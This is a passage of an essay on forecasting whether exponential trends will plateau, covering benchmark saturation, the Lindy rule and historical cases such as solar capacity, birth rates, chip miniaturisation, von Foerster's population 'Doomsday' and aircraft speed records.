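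Forecasting such a trend therefore means forecasting inventions. The record of earlier methods helps somewhat, though five methods give only four intervals between arrivals. When marketers asked Modis whether a rival's powerful new product would ruin his forecasts, he would ask how often rivals had launched such products during the period the data covered. They usually answered "many times," and he told them the forecast already allowed for more. People who extend a trend across several methods similarly assume that new methods will keep arriving at about the old pace. That assumption is reasonable while the number of researchers and their funding keep growing, but it becomes less so when either falls.

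In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists AI landmarks that include modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason step by step in 2024. He expects the next method to take over roughly when the current one stops working, because AI companies have little reason to gamble on a new approach while the old one still improves with scale, and they already have many untried proposals to turn to when it no longer does. He predicts "a few months of confusion" and then renewed progress.

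The first half of this argument convincingly explains why a successor may not be visible while the current method is doing well, which makes a lack of visible successors weak evidence for a plateau. The prediction of a few months is much more speculative, since even many proposals may not include one that works. A successor may also be feasible and still find no buyer, which is how Alexander himself explains why airspeed records stopped rising.

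### Scores that cannot go higher

Some plateaus come from the way a trend is measured. A test score cannot exceed 100 percent, so it has to flatten even if the underlying ability keeps growing at the same pace. In the table below, the number of right answers per wrong answer doubles every period.

| Period | Right answers per wrong answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
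| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 4 | 80% |
| 5 | 8 | 89% |
| 6 | 16 | 94% |
| 7 | 32 | 97% |

The score gains 17 points in the second period and only 3 in the last, although the second column grows exponentially throughout. The scores follow the logistic formula exactly, with a ceiling of 100 percent. An S-curve will therefore fit them very well and give the correct ceiling, but this shows only that the test has a maximum mark. The share of wrong answers is more informative when scores are near the maximum, because it keeps falling by about half each period.

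False plateaus of this kind are common in AI. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language model tests and classed nearly half as saturated. Older tests were more likely to be saturated. For each test, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap that chance alone might produce. A small result means the test no longer separates the leading models. Keeping the questions private did not seem to protect a test from saturation, but having experts write or select them helped.

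The exact share depends on how much weight the method gives to test size. Larger tests have smaller chance errors, but Akhtar and colleagues reduced the effect of size so that a few enormous tests would not dominate. When they used the full test size, only 18 percent of the tests stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, although the ranking of the tests hardly changed. So "nearly half" is a rough figure, but the finding that some tests are much more saturated than others is solid.

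Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation. In both, the leading models score about the same, but in stagnation they score well below the highest score the test allows. A saturated test can no longer measure much progress, so scores that level off at 95 percent are almost worthless as evidence of a technological ceiling. On a stagnant test, the models may have stopped improving, perhaps until a new method comes along, or the test may be too noisy to show the differences between them. A plateau at 30 percent therefore deserves attention if the test is well made. In practice, saturation and stagnation are hard to tell apart because few tests come with a reliable estimate of their noise or of the highest achievable score.

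### The Lindy rule

When forecasters know neither the ceiling nor the process behind a trend, they can still go by its age. The Lindy rule is the default assumption that a process of unknown workings will last about as long again as it has lasted already. Alexander applied it to AI in May 2026, in his Astral Codex Ten essay on sigmoids. For a trend of age A, the rule gives this chance of lasting at least s more years:

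A / (A + s)

Alexander dates the current period of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old. Under the rule, the chance that it lasts two more years is 7/9, or 78 percent, and the chance that it lasts seven more is one half. Seven more years is therefore the median, though Alexander writes that the trend should continue that long "on average". The mean is infinite, because the rule leaves a small chance of extremely long survival.

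The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula in 1993 by imagining an observer who comes upon a process at a random moment of its life. The observer has an even chance of arriving in the first half, when the process will last at least as long again as it already has. More generally, the remaining life is at least s if the observer arrives within the first A/(A + s) of the whole. Gott had used this reasoning in 1969, when the Berlin Wall was eight years old, to predict that it would stand for between 2.66 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) reports two larger tests of Gott's 95 percent range, which predicts that a thing will last for between 1/39 of its current age and 39 times that age. Of the 44 New York plays running when Gott's article appeared, 42 had closed by 2016, all within the range. The rule of about 94 percent of 313 world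 leaders also ended within it. Because the range is so wide, these results show only that the rule is not badly wrong.

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, also derives the rule in a way that suits technology better. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but nobody knows what that chance is. If it were high, the trend would probably have ended already, so each year the trend continues is further evidence that the chance is low. The longer a trend has lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue, even though its yearly chance of ending hasn't changed.

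The rule extends easily to thresholds. If a trend doubles every D years and a threshold is d doublings away, the trend has to last d × D more years. Its chance of getting there is A/(A + d × D). For a seven-year-old trend that doubles every six months, a threshold six doublings away takes three more years, and the chance is 7/10. If the trend has doubled n times so far, then A equals n × D, the doubling time cancels out, and the chance becomes

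n / (n + d)

The seven-year-old trend has doubled 14 times, so the chance is 14/20, again 70 percent.

| Doublings so far | Threshold 2 doublings away | 6 doublings away | 30 doublings away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 45% | 14% |
| 10 | 83% | 63% | 25% |
| 20 | 91% | 77% | 40% |
| 40 | 95% | 87% | 57% |

The rule thus favours the plateau-first view when the threshold is further away than the trend has already come, and counts against it when the threshold is closer. These figures somewhat understate the chance of eventually reaching the threshold, because Alexander's rule predicts when a trend will change shape, and that change may be a slowdown that only delays the crossing, or even an acceleration.

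### Weaknesses of the rule

The estimate depends heavily on when the trend began. Alexander admits that people choose 2019 "sort of arbitrarily", and his list of landmarks includes other dates. The chance that AI progress ends within two years is 50 percent if the trend began with step-by-step reasoning in 2024, 18 percent if it began with the transformer in 2017, 11 percent if with deep learning in 2010, and about 3 percent if with the first neural networks in the 1950s. Each date marks the start of something real, so a forecaster who picks one after seeing the results can get nearly any answer.

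In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander also uses the rule to estimate when new AI methods will arrive. The transformer was nine years old at the time, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine more years, with a 25 percent chance of three years or less. For an advance on the scale of deep learning, the median is sixteen years, with a 25 percent chance of about five years or less. He uses these estimates to argue against people who think human-level AI is safely far off because it needs new methods.

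The forecast also depends on whether the forecaster treats the trend's duration or its height as unknown. If a forecaster applies the same reasoning to the level of the quantity, the median ceiling is twice today's level, or one more doubling. The chance of six more doublings is then 1 in 64, compared with 70 percent in the earlier example. Sandberg and colleagues mention the forecast of twice today's level but warn that true ceilings have often been far higher. They also give a reason for applying the reasoning to time instead. An S-curve spends most of its life near the bottom or near the top, so it is unlikely to be about halfway up at a random moment.

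The physicist Carlton Caves raises the most basic objection. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he says Gott's argument about random moments works only while the observer does not know the thing's age. Once the observer knows the age, according to Caves, the forecast depends on how long things of that kind usually last. In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs owned by people in his department and picked the six that were over ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and all six dogs were dead by 2008.

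Ord's analysis explains how the rule can pass Gott's tests and fail with old dogs. The rule is right on balance across all ages but often badly wrong about a particular case. If someone guessed, in each year of every person's life, that the person would live for as many more years as they had already lived, exactly half of the guesses would be too low and half too high. But nearly all the guesses for children would be too low, and nearly all those for the elderly would be too high.

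Caves would use the rule only for things with no identifiable time scale. Technological trends usually have one, such as the time it takes to build a factory or the number of years for which a budget can keep doubling. They can also be compared with how long trends in other technologies lasted. A forecaster who knew that similar trends nearly always stopped within ten years would be foolish to give a nine-year-old trend an even chance of lasting nine more.

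Alexander largely agrees. He writes that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand the process that generates it. An epidemiologist who knows how quickly a disease spreads and how many people can catch it does not need the Lindy rule. For AI, he mentions forecasters who model the supply of data centres and expect that scaling can continue at its present rate for another few years. He reserves the rule for readers who distrust such models, and he expects critics who have no model of their own to start from it.

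That demand is fair, but the default is weaker than it may sound. If a trend has an even chance of ending within seven years, and a 22 percent chance of ending within two, it makes sense to plan both for it to end and for it to continue, without being confident of either.

Knowing the process behind a trend can also show directly how high its ceiling could be, which neither the trend's age nor curve-fitting can do. For example, a disease cannot infect more people than there are. Even partial knowledge helps. Sandberg and colleagues made 500 estimates of a ceiling whose true value was 1, each from five noisy points before the inflection. Their estimates averaged 0.88 when they did not know the growth rate and 1.04 when they did, although individual estimates still varied a good deal.

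### The argument from absurd consequences

Many people reject a trend without any model or curve, because of where it would lead. Their argument usually runs like this:

1. The quantity has been growing at a steady rate.
2. If it kept growing at that rate for long enough, some consequence would follow.
3. That consequence is absurd.
4. So the quantity will stop growing at that rate before then.
5. So it will stop before it has large effects on society.

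The American population, which Pearl studied, doubled about every 26 years between 1790 and 1910. At that rate there would be more than 50 people on every square metre of American land by the year 2500. This is impossible, so the growth had to slow, and steps 1 to 4 of the argument are sound. But the argument was equally compatible with a ceiling of 197 million, 331 million or 10 billion. In 1910 that density was still about 22 doublings away, and anyone planning schools or railways needed to know about the next two.

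Step 5 fails because the argument shows that the trend has a ceiling below the absurd level, but not that the ceiling is below the threshold for large effects. That threshold may be many doublings lower. To repair the step, someone would have to show that the threshold itself is absurd, or that something stops the trend much earlier than physics or arithmetic requires.

"Absurd" in step 3 is also ambiguous. It may mean impossible, as with the crowd, or unlike anything that has happened before. In the second sense, the premise is a judgement of probability, so step 4 no longer follows with certainty. The judgement can still be a good one, because most predictions of drastic change are wrong, and a forecaster who has counted how often similar predictions came true may reasonably start with a low probability.

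Suppose a sceptic gives a trend a 1 percent chance of crossing a threshold ten doublings away, and spreads the other 99 percent evenly over ceilings within those ten doublings. Each doubling that passes rules out a tenth of the possible ceilings, so the chance of crossing should rise to about 2 percent after five doublings and about 9 percent after nine. The trend's early progress is only weak evidence against the sceptic's doubt, and the sceptic can reasonably stay doubtful for a long time. But a sceptic who had put most of the 99 percent on the next two doublings would have to revise that forecast after the second. A sceptic who keeps moving the expected ceiling just ahead of the latest measurement isn't learning from the data.

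A low starting probability is fair evidence when it is based on a record of comparable cases and concerns the effect in dispute. It is much weaker evidence when it is based on a sense that the consequence is strange, because people who habitually expect steep trends to slow will find the later stages of any exponential trend strange. A low probability for an extreme consequence also doesn't imply a low probability for a moderate one. Even if a technology is very unlikely to make the economy double every month, that is almost no reason to doubt that it could replace a large share of office work.

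## Trends that outran predictions of their end, and trends that stopped short

Forecasters have predicted the end of many trends over the past seventy years, and enough time has passed to check many of their predictions. Some of the trends continued for decades, and others stopped before almost anyone expected. People tend to cite the cases that suit their argument, so individual cases are most useful for showing why a trend continued or stopped. Estimating how often trends continue requires larger samples, which a few researchers have collected for technology costs.

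### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected in its 2009 *World Energy Outlook* that the world's solar capacity would grow from about 23 gigawatts to 244 gigawatts by 2030. Capacity passed that level in 2016. By the end of 2024 the International Renewable Energy Agency counted 1,865 gigawatts, more than seven times what the IEA had projected for 2030. The IEA's figures implied that capacity would double about every six years, but it doubled about every two and a half.

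On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes a chart by the researcher A. E. Hoekstra that compares successive editions of the *Outlook* with actual installations. Year after year, the IEA projected that annual installations would level off or even dip, but they kept growing.

The IEA says its main scenarios show where existing policies lead and are not forecasts. Solar power depended heavily on subsidies in 2009, and governments could have withdrawn them. But these points explain one low projection better than a long run of them. Subsidised sales made panels cheaper, and cheaper panels made it easier for governments to support more of them. A projection that held policy fixed therefore left out part of what drove the growth.

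### Birth rates

United Nations demographers made a similar mistake about falling birth rates, which they measure by the number of children a woman would have over her life at current rates. Without migration, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to stay constant. The 1980 projections assumed that countries below this level would climb back to it. Later editions used lower targets, and since 2012 the UN has used a statistical model instead, but its projections have still tended to show low rates recovering.

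Do the Math's *whiff after whiff* (2024) compares UN projections made between 2010 and 2019 with the rates that followed.

| Country | Rate in 2010 | Rate in 2019 | What the UN mostly expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1.22 | 0.91 | a rise |
| Finland | 1.86 | 1.36 | a rise |
| United States | 1.93 | 1.69 | a rise |
| China | 1.69 | 1.50 | a slow rise |
| Bhutan | 2.30 | 1.46 | a slower fall |
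| India | 2.60 | 2.11 | a slower fall |

The comparison includes South Korea, Finland and Bhutan because their birth rates fell unusually far, and projections for such countries will nearly always turn out too high. India, China and the United States are a fairer test because the blog chose them for their size, and the UN overestimated the rates in all three. The UN seems to have made the opposite error in countries with high birth rates. A reader who has published on the subject pointed out in a comment on the post that rates had fallen less than the UN expected in most of the countries where most future births will occur. The demographers apparently assumed too readily that all countries would converge.

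These errors had little effect on the accuracy of forecasts of the world's total population. Most of the UN's past projections were within 1 or 2 percent of later estimates, and none was off by more than 5 percent, according to Our World in Data. In 1968, the UN projected 4.46 billion people for 1980, and the actual number was 4.44 billion. The forecasts were close because most of the people who will be alive in ten years have already been born, and because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The same projections would have been much less useful for planning South Korea's schools.

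Alexander thinks South Korea's fertility decline may have ended in 2025, but one good year is weak evidence. Geruso and Spears (2026) found in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* that where the number of children women had over their lifetimes had fallen low, it had not later rebounded. They also note that policies to encourage births can change annual fertility figures considerably without much changing the lifetime number.

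### Chip miniaturisation

Solar panels and birth rates surprised forecasters who were looking mainly at the numbers, whereas chip engineers had specific physical reasons to expect progress to halt. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) recounts two waves of warnings. The first came in the mid-1970s, when a chip held about ten thousand components and its finest details were approaching 3 micrometres. Experienced engineers published many articles arguing that progress would soon end, and Moravec lists the obstacles they named and the remedies the industry found.

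| Obstacle in the mid-1970s | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Details were almost as small as the wavelength of the light used to print them | Light of shorter wavelength |
| Each component contained so few impurity atoms that chance variation would ruin it | A more precise way of implanting impurities |
| Strong electric fields across tiny gaps moved atoms through the crystal | Lower voltages |
| Neighbouring wires disturbed each other's signals | Better insulators and shielding |
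| Chips would produce too much heat | More efficient transistors and better heat sinks |
| Chips would need too many outside connections | Denser pins |
| Radiation made small memory cells lose their contents | Packaging free of radioactive material |

Many of the solutions had existed in research laboratories for years. By Moravec's account, the engineers who wrote the warnings were busy perfecting existing processes and had barely noticed them. Once the need became acute, companies spent enormous sums turning the solutions into products, and progress sped up.

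A second wave of warnings came in 1996, when scientific magazines and national newspapers reported that progress might end within about a decade. Circuit details were reaching 0.1 micrometres, so electrons would soon "tunnel" through the barriers meant to hold them in transistors. Wiring was crowding out components, heat was rising, and a new factory cost nearly a billion dollars. Moravec was unimpressed, because he expected the industry to switch to devices that exploit quantum effects, such as single-electron transistors, when it needed them.

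He was right that miniaturisation would continue but wrong about how. Manufacturers kept the conventional transistor and changed its materials and shape. Intel's Pentium 4 of 2004 had 125 million transistors, and Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion, spread over two joined chips. Companies now pay more than ten billion dollars for a factory that makes the most advanced chips.

Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, leveled off. Intel sold a 200-megahertz processor in 1995 and a 3.8-gigahertz one in 2004, a nineteenfold rise in nine years. It then cancelled a planned 4-gigahertz version, and twenty years later the fastest desktop processors reached only about 6 gigahertz, in short bursts. The cause was heat, which engineers had listed in both the 1970s and 1996. The power a chip uses for switching rises in proportion to its clock speed and to the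 square of its voltage. For decades engineers had lowered the voltage as they shrank the transistors, which offset the heat from faster switching. This stopped working at around one volt, because at lower voltages transistors leak too much current when they are supposed to be off.

People who predicted in 1996 that chips would improve for only another decade were about right on clock speed but badly wrong on the number of components. Manufacturers responded to the stall in clock speed by putting several processors on each chip, which helps only when a program can divide its work among them. Computing also kept getting cheaper, but more slowly. Moravec estimated that the computing power a dollar could buy was doubling every twelve months in the late 1990s, and he thought the pace might quicken further. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) found a doubling time of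 about two and a half years for graphics processors sold between 2006 and 2021.

### The population "Doomsday" of 2026

World population is the best-known example of a trend that fitted a formula closely and then departed from it. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) extrapolated its growth and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population is not a technology, but they linked its growth to human cooperation and technique, so their reasoning resembles forecasts of technical progress.

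They began with animals that compete for limited space. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply more slowly as their numbers rise, and their population follows a logistic curve. People can communicate and form coalitions, however, and von Foerster and colleagues argued that a larger population may therefore be better at overcoming natural hazards. They expressed this by letting the growth rate rise with the population, N:

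growth rate = a × N^(1/k)

If k is 1, a population twice as large grows by twice the percentage each year. This produces hyperbolic growth, which is faster than exponential growth and reaches infinity on a definite date, T:

N = K / (T − t)^k

Here t is the year, and K, k and T are constants estimated from data. Von Foerster and colleagues found 24 independent estimates of world population in the literature, ranging from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit gave K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and T = 2026.87, with a margin of five and a half years on T. The estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7 percent, which is small for two thousand years of patchy records. The .87 corresponds to mid-November. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, explains that the 13th was chosen as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

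If distance is measured in doublings, von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated much further than their data reached. They defended the forecast partly by pointing out that it reached only 4 percent beyond their data, which is true in years. But in hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes only about half of the time that remains. Their curve doubles about five times between the time of Christ and 1960, and then infinitely many times in the next 67 years.

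They also expected food production to keep up with the population for at least three more generations, because it had done so through every technical revolution of the past hundred. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". They did not expect this to happen, but used the date to argue for birth control. They wanted the world to cut its birth rate by about half, to little more than two children per family. TIME (1960) reported that von Foerster did not believe in the infinite population and was using the equation to get attention.

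The next table compares their formula with the actual population, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years the world had more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two follow-ups, *Is Doomsday on Target?* (Science, 1975) and his own *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (1987). The population fell behind the formula around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), but Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* says it was still ahead in 1994.

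By then the population growth rate had been falling for about thirty years. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) reports that it peaked at about 2.3 percent a year in 1963. The formula required only about 1.6 percent that year, so the population pulled ahead of it. By 1980 the formula required 2.1 percent and the actual rate was below 2, but the population stayed ahead for more than a decade. In 1987, anyone who checked only the total would have thought the trend was still strong, though they could have seen from the growth rate that it was weakening.

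The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen said of von Foerster in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." The economic demographer Dean Spears told the magazine that the formula rested on a misunderstanding of population growth, which came mainly from fewer children dying rather than from people having more of them. Death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survive, families tend to have fewer. Women also gained more education, paid work and contraception, and people moved from farms, where children could help with the work, to cities, where they mostly cost money. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. That is about the cut von Foerster and colleagues had called for, but it happened mostly without the control system they had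 in mind.

Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, repeated the analysis with population figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted the inverse of the population, 1/N. Hyperbolic growth appears on this plot as a straight line that falls to zero in the year the population would become infinite. The figures from 1700 to 2000 closely follow a line that reaches zero in 2030, a few years later than the original date. But the line doesn't fit the centuries before 1700, when growth was much slower. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

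The hyperbolic trend was therefore about 260 years old in 1960, not 2,000. Under the Lindy rule, its chance of ending by 1993 would have been 11 percent, or less than 2 percent with the earlier starting date.

After 2000 the figures bend away from the line, and Yakovenko replaced the infinite population with a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030. This peak already looks too low, since Popular Science put the population at around 8.3 billion in October 2026, though the World Bank figures he used run slightly lower than the UN's. He also projects a steep fall to 5.8 billion by 2062, because his formula is symmetrical around its peak, much as Pearl's ceiling for the American population followed from the symmetry of the logistic curve. Südostschweiz's *Weltuntergang am 13. November 2026?* (2026) cites the UN's 2024 projection that the population will rise to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Aris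 (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports a newer estimate by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who expect the peak in 2056. Forecasters now agree that hyperbolic growth is over, but their estimates of the peak differ by more than fifty years.

In a retrospective for Science in October 2026, the economist Javier Birchenall wrote that the world had not come anywhere near the predicted singularity, according to Südostschweiz. Critics had called the forecast "manifestly absurd" from the start, and they were right that the population would not become infinite, but it still nearly tripled between 1960 and 2026. Yakovenko found that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in step with the population from 1700 to 2000, by about 18 parts per million per additional billion people, and that half of the increase since 1700 came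 after 1987. The two rose together partly because industry grew at the same time, so population growth alone does not explain the rise in carbon dioxide. Even so, a reader in 1960 who dismissed the whole trend because its endpoint was absurd would have failed to anticipate very large changes in both population and carbon dioxide.

### Aircraft speed

Aircraft speed rose for about seventy years and then stopped. Each entry in this table was the official world speed record at the time.

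| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | piston engine and propeller | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | early turbojet | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | turbojet with afterburner | 1,822 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | turbojet that works partly as a ramjet | 3,331 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | the same type | 3,530 |

Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, so the piston aircraft of 1939 were close to a speed limit that jet engines later removed. Afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust, then took aircraft well past the speed of sound. At very high speeds a ramjet works better still, because the aircraft's motion compresses the incoming air and the engine needs no compressor. The engines of the YF-12A and SR-71 sent part of the air around their core to get some of this benefit. A forecaster in 1965 could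 have looked back on 26 years in which the speed record had risen more than fourfold and each new type of engine had arrived in time to continue the rise. The record rose by 6 percent over the next eleven years and hasn't risen in the fifty years since.

Faster aircraft were hard to build because air heats an aircraft's skin to several hundred degrees at three times the speed of sound, and Lockheed had to make the SR-71 largely of titanium. But higher speeds were physically possible, since the rocket-powered X-15, launched from a bomber in flight, had reached 7,274 kilometres an hour in 1967. Alexander argues that progress stopped because faster aircraft had no buyer. The SR-71 was a spy plane, and satellites could take many of the same pictures without risking a pilot.

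Passenger aircraft passed the speed of sound, but airlines later gave up supersonic flight. Concorde entered service in January 1976, a few months before the SR-71 set its speed record. It carried about 100 people at more than twice the speed of other airliners and crossed between London and New York in about three and a half hours. The technology worked for 27 years, but Concorde used several times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747, and bans on sonic booms over land kept it mostly to ocean routes. Only fourteen Concordes flew for airlines. The Soviet Union's Tupolev Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year, and in 1971 the US Congress stopped funding an American competitor before anyone had built one.

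After a Concorde crashed outside Paris in July 2000 and killed 113 people, the airlines grounded the fleet for more than a year. They resumed flights just as air travel slumped after the attacks of September 2001. British Airways and Air France retired the aircraft in 2003, citing weak demand and rising maintenance costs. In June 2025 the US president ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land, which removes one obstacle to supersonic travel but does not reduce the fuel it requires.

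Concorde could cross the Atlantic in half a working day, but few people could afford the fare, and the wider change in travel that its designers had hoped for never came.

### Why trends stop

In these cases, physical limits usually stopped a particular method, and whether a new one replaced it depended on money. Chipmakers in the 1970s faced at least as many physical obstacles as aircraft designers did. They overcame them because customers would pay for every improvement, and each improvement brought in new customers. Moravec's rule that "where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way" is too strong, because Intel had a strong incentive to keep raising clock speeds, which its customers had bought eagerly for years, but could not get rid of the heat at a price they would accept. Still, a forecaster who finds a physical obstacle should ask what getting around it would be worth.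 A plateau is less likely when demand is strong, and a trend can stop well short of any physical limit for lack of demand.

Population growth stopped accelerating for a different reason. Its main driver was a fall in child deaths, which could happen only once. No one could have learned this from a formula based on two thousand years of population totals, but a demographer who separated births from deaths could have seen it, and Spears says specialists in 1960 already understood it. Technologies can also have drivers that run out. For example, a company can cut costs by moving its factories to a cheaper country, but eventually there will be no cheaper country left.

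People sometimes try to stop a trend because they dislike where it is going, as with the bans on sonic booms. Fear of overpopulation led to harsher measures, including forced sterilisation in India between 1975 and 1977 and China's one-child policy from 1979. Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen without them. On this evidence, opposition can stop a trend but often gets credit for a slowdown that would have happened anyway.

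### Tests on many technologies

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often trends continue, because people remember the spectacular misses. Some researchers have therefore tested forecasts on every technology for which they could find good cost records. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies. They fitted six formulas to only the data up to a given past year, then compared the resulting forecasts with later costs.

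The best forecasts came from Wright's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. Moore's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, was almost as good. The two are hard to tell apart because production tended to grow exponentially. Errors increased smoothly with the length of the forecast. The square root of the logarithmic error typically grew by 0.025 for each additional year ahead, so doubling the length of the forecast roughly quadruples the error.

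Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such forecasts should miss. They assumed that a technology's cost falls by a steady average percentage each year, plus or minus a random shock that never fades. Leaving aside a correction for shocks that carry over from one year to the next, the typical error is approximately

error = s × √(h + h²/m)

Here s is the size of a typical yearly shock, h is the number of years ahead, m is the number of years of past data, and the error is again in logarithms. The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the average pace, and it is the larger of the two once the forecast covers more years than the past data.

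Suppose a cost has fallen by 10 percent a year for ten years, with typical shocks of 10 percent. The central forecast for twenty years ahead is about an eighth of today's cost, and the formula gives a typical range from a quarter to an eighteenth. If some social effect requires the cost to fall to a fifth of today's level, the chance that it will have done so by then is roughly three in four. This forecast is less certain than a trend line on a chart would imply, but it is much more useful than the general claim that all trends end.

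Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, and the errors of past forecasts matched the predicted pattern well. Their model does not damp the trend or give it a ceiling or floor. If technology costs often stopped falling within a decade or two, the forecasts would have been too optimistic far more often than too pessimistic, and the fit would have been poor. In the forecasting competitions, by contrast, damping clearly helped with sales and economic series.

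*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares past expert forecasts of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies with the forecasts that Wright's and Moore's laws would have produced at the time. The actual costs fell within the laws' forecast ranges much more often than within the experts', and the laws' central forecasts were closer. Nearly all the forecasts of both kinds underestimated how far costs would fall. Six technologies are a small sample, and unusually strong government support for energy in those years may explain why even the laws' forecasts were mostly too high. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that experts generally get carried away by enthusiasm for their own field.

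The samples are also biased towards technologies that lasted, because researchers need many years of measurements, and inventions that failed early rarely leave such records. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, so their results apply to trends that are already well established. All three tests measured mainly costs, which would hardly reflect the plateaus in clock speed and airliner speed, because computing and air travel kept getting cheaper after both speeds had levelled off.

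## How steady progress can produce sudden effects

A steady trend can run for decades without visible effects and then change a great deal within a few years. This can happen when a machine competes with a rival whose ability stays the same, when buyers choose the cheaper of two options, or when a job has many steps that all have to go right.

### A rival of fixed strength

The Elo system converts the gap between two players' ratings into the share of points the first player should win, counting a draw as half a point. If D is the first player's lead, which is negative for the weaker player, then

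expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A chess player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent has an expected score of 64 percent. In *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), the computer scientist Ed Felten writes that chess programs have historically improved by about 50 points a year. The table shows a program improving at this pace against a human whose rating stays the same.

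| Year | Program's lead | Program's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 1% |
| 4 | −600 | 3% |
| 8 | −400 | 9% |
| 12 | −200 | 24% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 20 | +200 | 76% |
| 24 | +400 | 91% |
| 28 | +600 | 97% |
| 32 | +800 | 99% |

The program's score rises by 8 percentage points in the first eight years and by 52 in the middle eight. A year near equality adds over 20 times as much to the score as the first year. Someone who followed only the results would see little change for a long time, even though they could have used the ratings to predict the year of equality from the start.

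The program never slows down, but its scores trace an S-curve because, like the test scores discussed earlier, they cannot exceed 100 percent.

Felten points out that "steady" depends partly on the choice of scale. Elo ratings of chess programs have risen along a straight line, but one could define a scale on which the ratio of two players' ratings, instead of the difference, predicts the result. On that scale the same progress is exponential. Both scales predict the same game results, so the swing in the table is the same on either.

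### A price that falls below another

Suppose a new machine does the same job as an old one, costs four times as much, and gets 10 percent cheaper every year. After 13 years it is still slightly more expensive than the old machine, and after 14 it is slightly cheaper. If buyers care only about price, the new machine sells nothing for 13 years and then takes the whole market. An observer could see this change coming by tracking the machine's price, but not by tracking its sales.

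Moravec applied this reasoning to AI in 1998. The biggest supercomputers then cost tens of millions of dollars, and he thought nobody would use one to imitate a single person when people were so much cheaper to hire. He expected human-like machines to make economic sense only when they cost less than humans, which he took to mean about $1,000 for the machine's "brain".

In real markets, the switch is usually more gradual. People who own the old machine have already paid for it, so they compare only its running costs with the full cost of a new one. Sellers of the old machine can also cut their prices. The new machine therefore tends to overtake the old one in sales years before it does in use.

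### Many steps in a row

If a job has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing is p^n. The table applies this to a job of 20 steps and gives the longest job that would succeed half the time.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Steps completed with 50% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
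| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 90 to 99 percent, its chance of completing a ten-step job without error rises from about 35 to 90 percent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that progress on short tasks can appear to slow while the length of the jobs a model can finish grows quickly. A model with accuracy p on each step can complete a job of ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. When p is close to 1, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles that length.

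A longer chain of steps delays the change but does not necessarily make it more sudden. If the error rate per step halves every year, the chance of success rises from 10 to 90 percent in about four and a half years, whether the job has 20 steps or 2,000.

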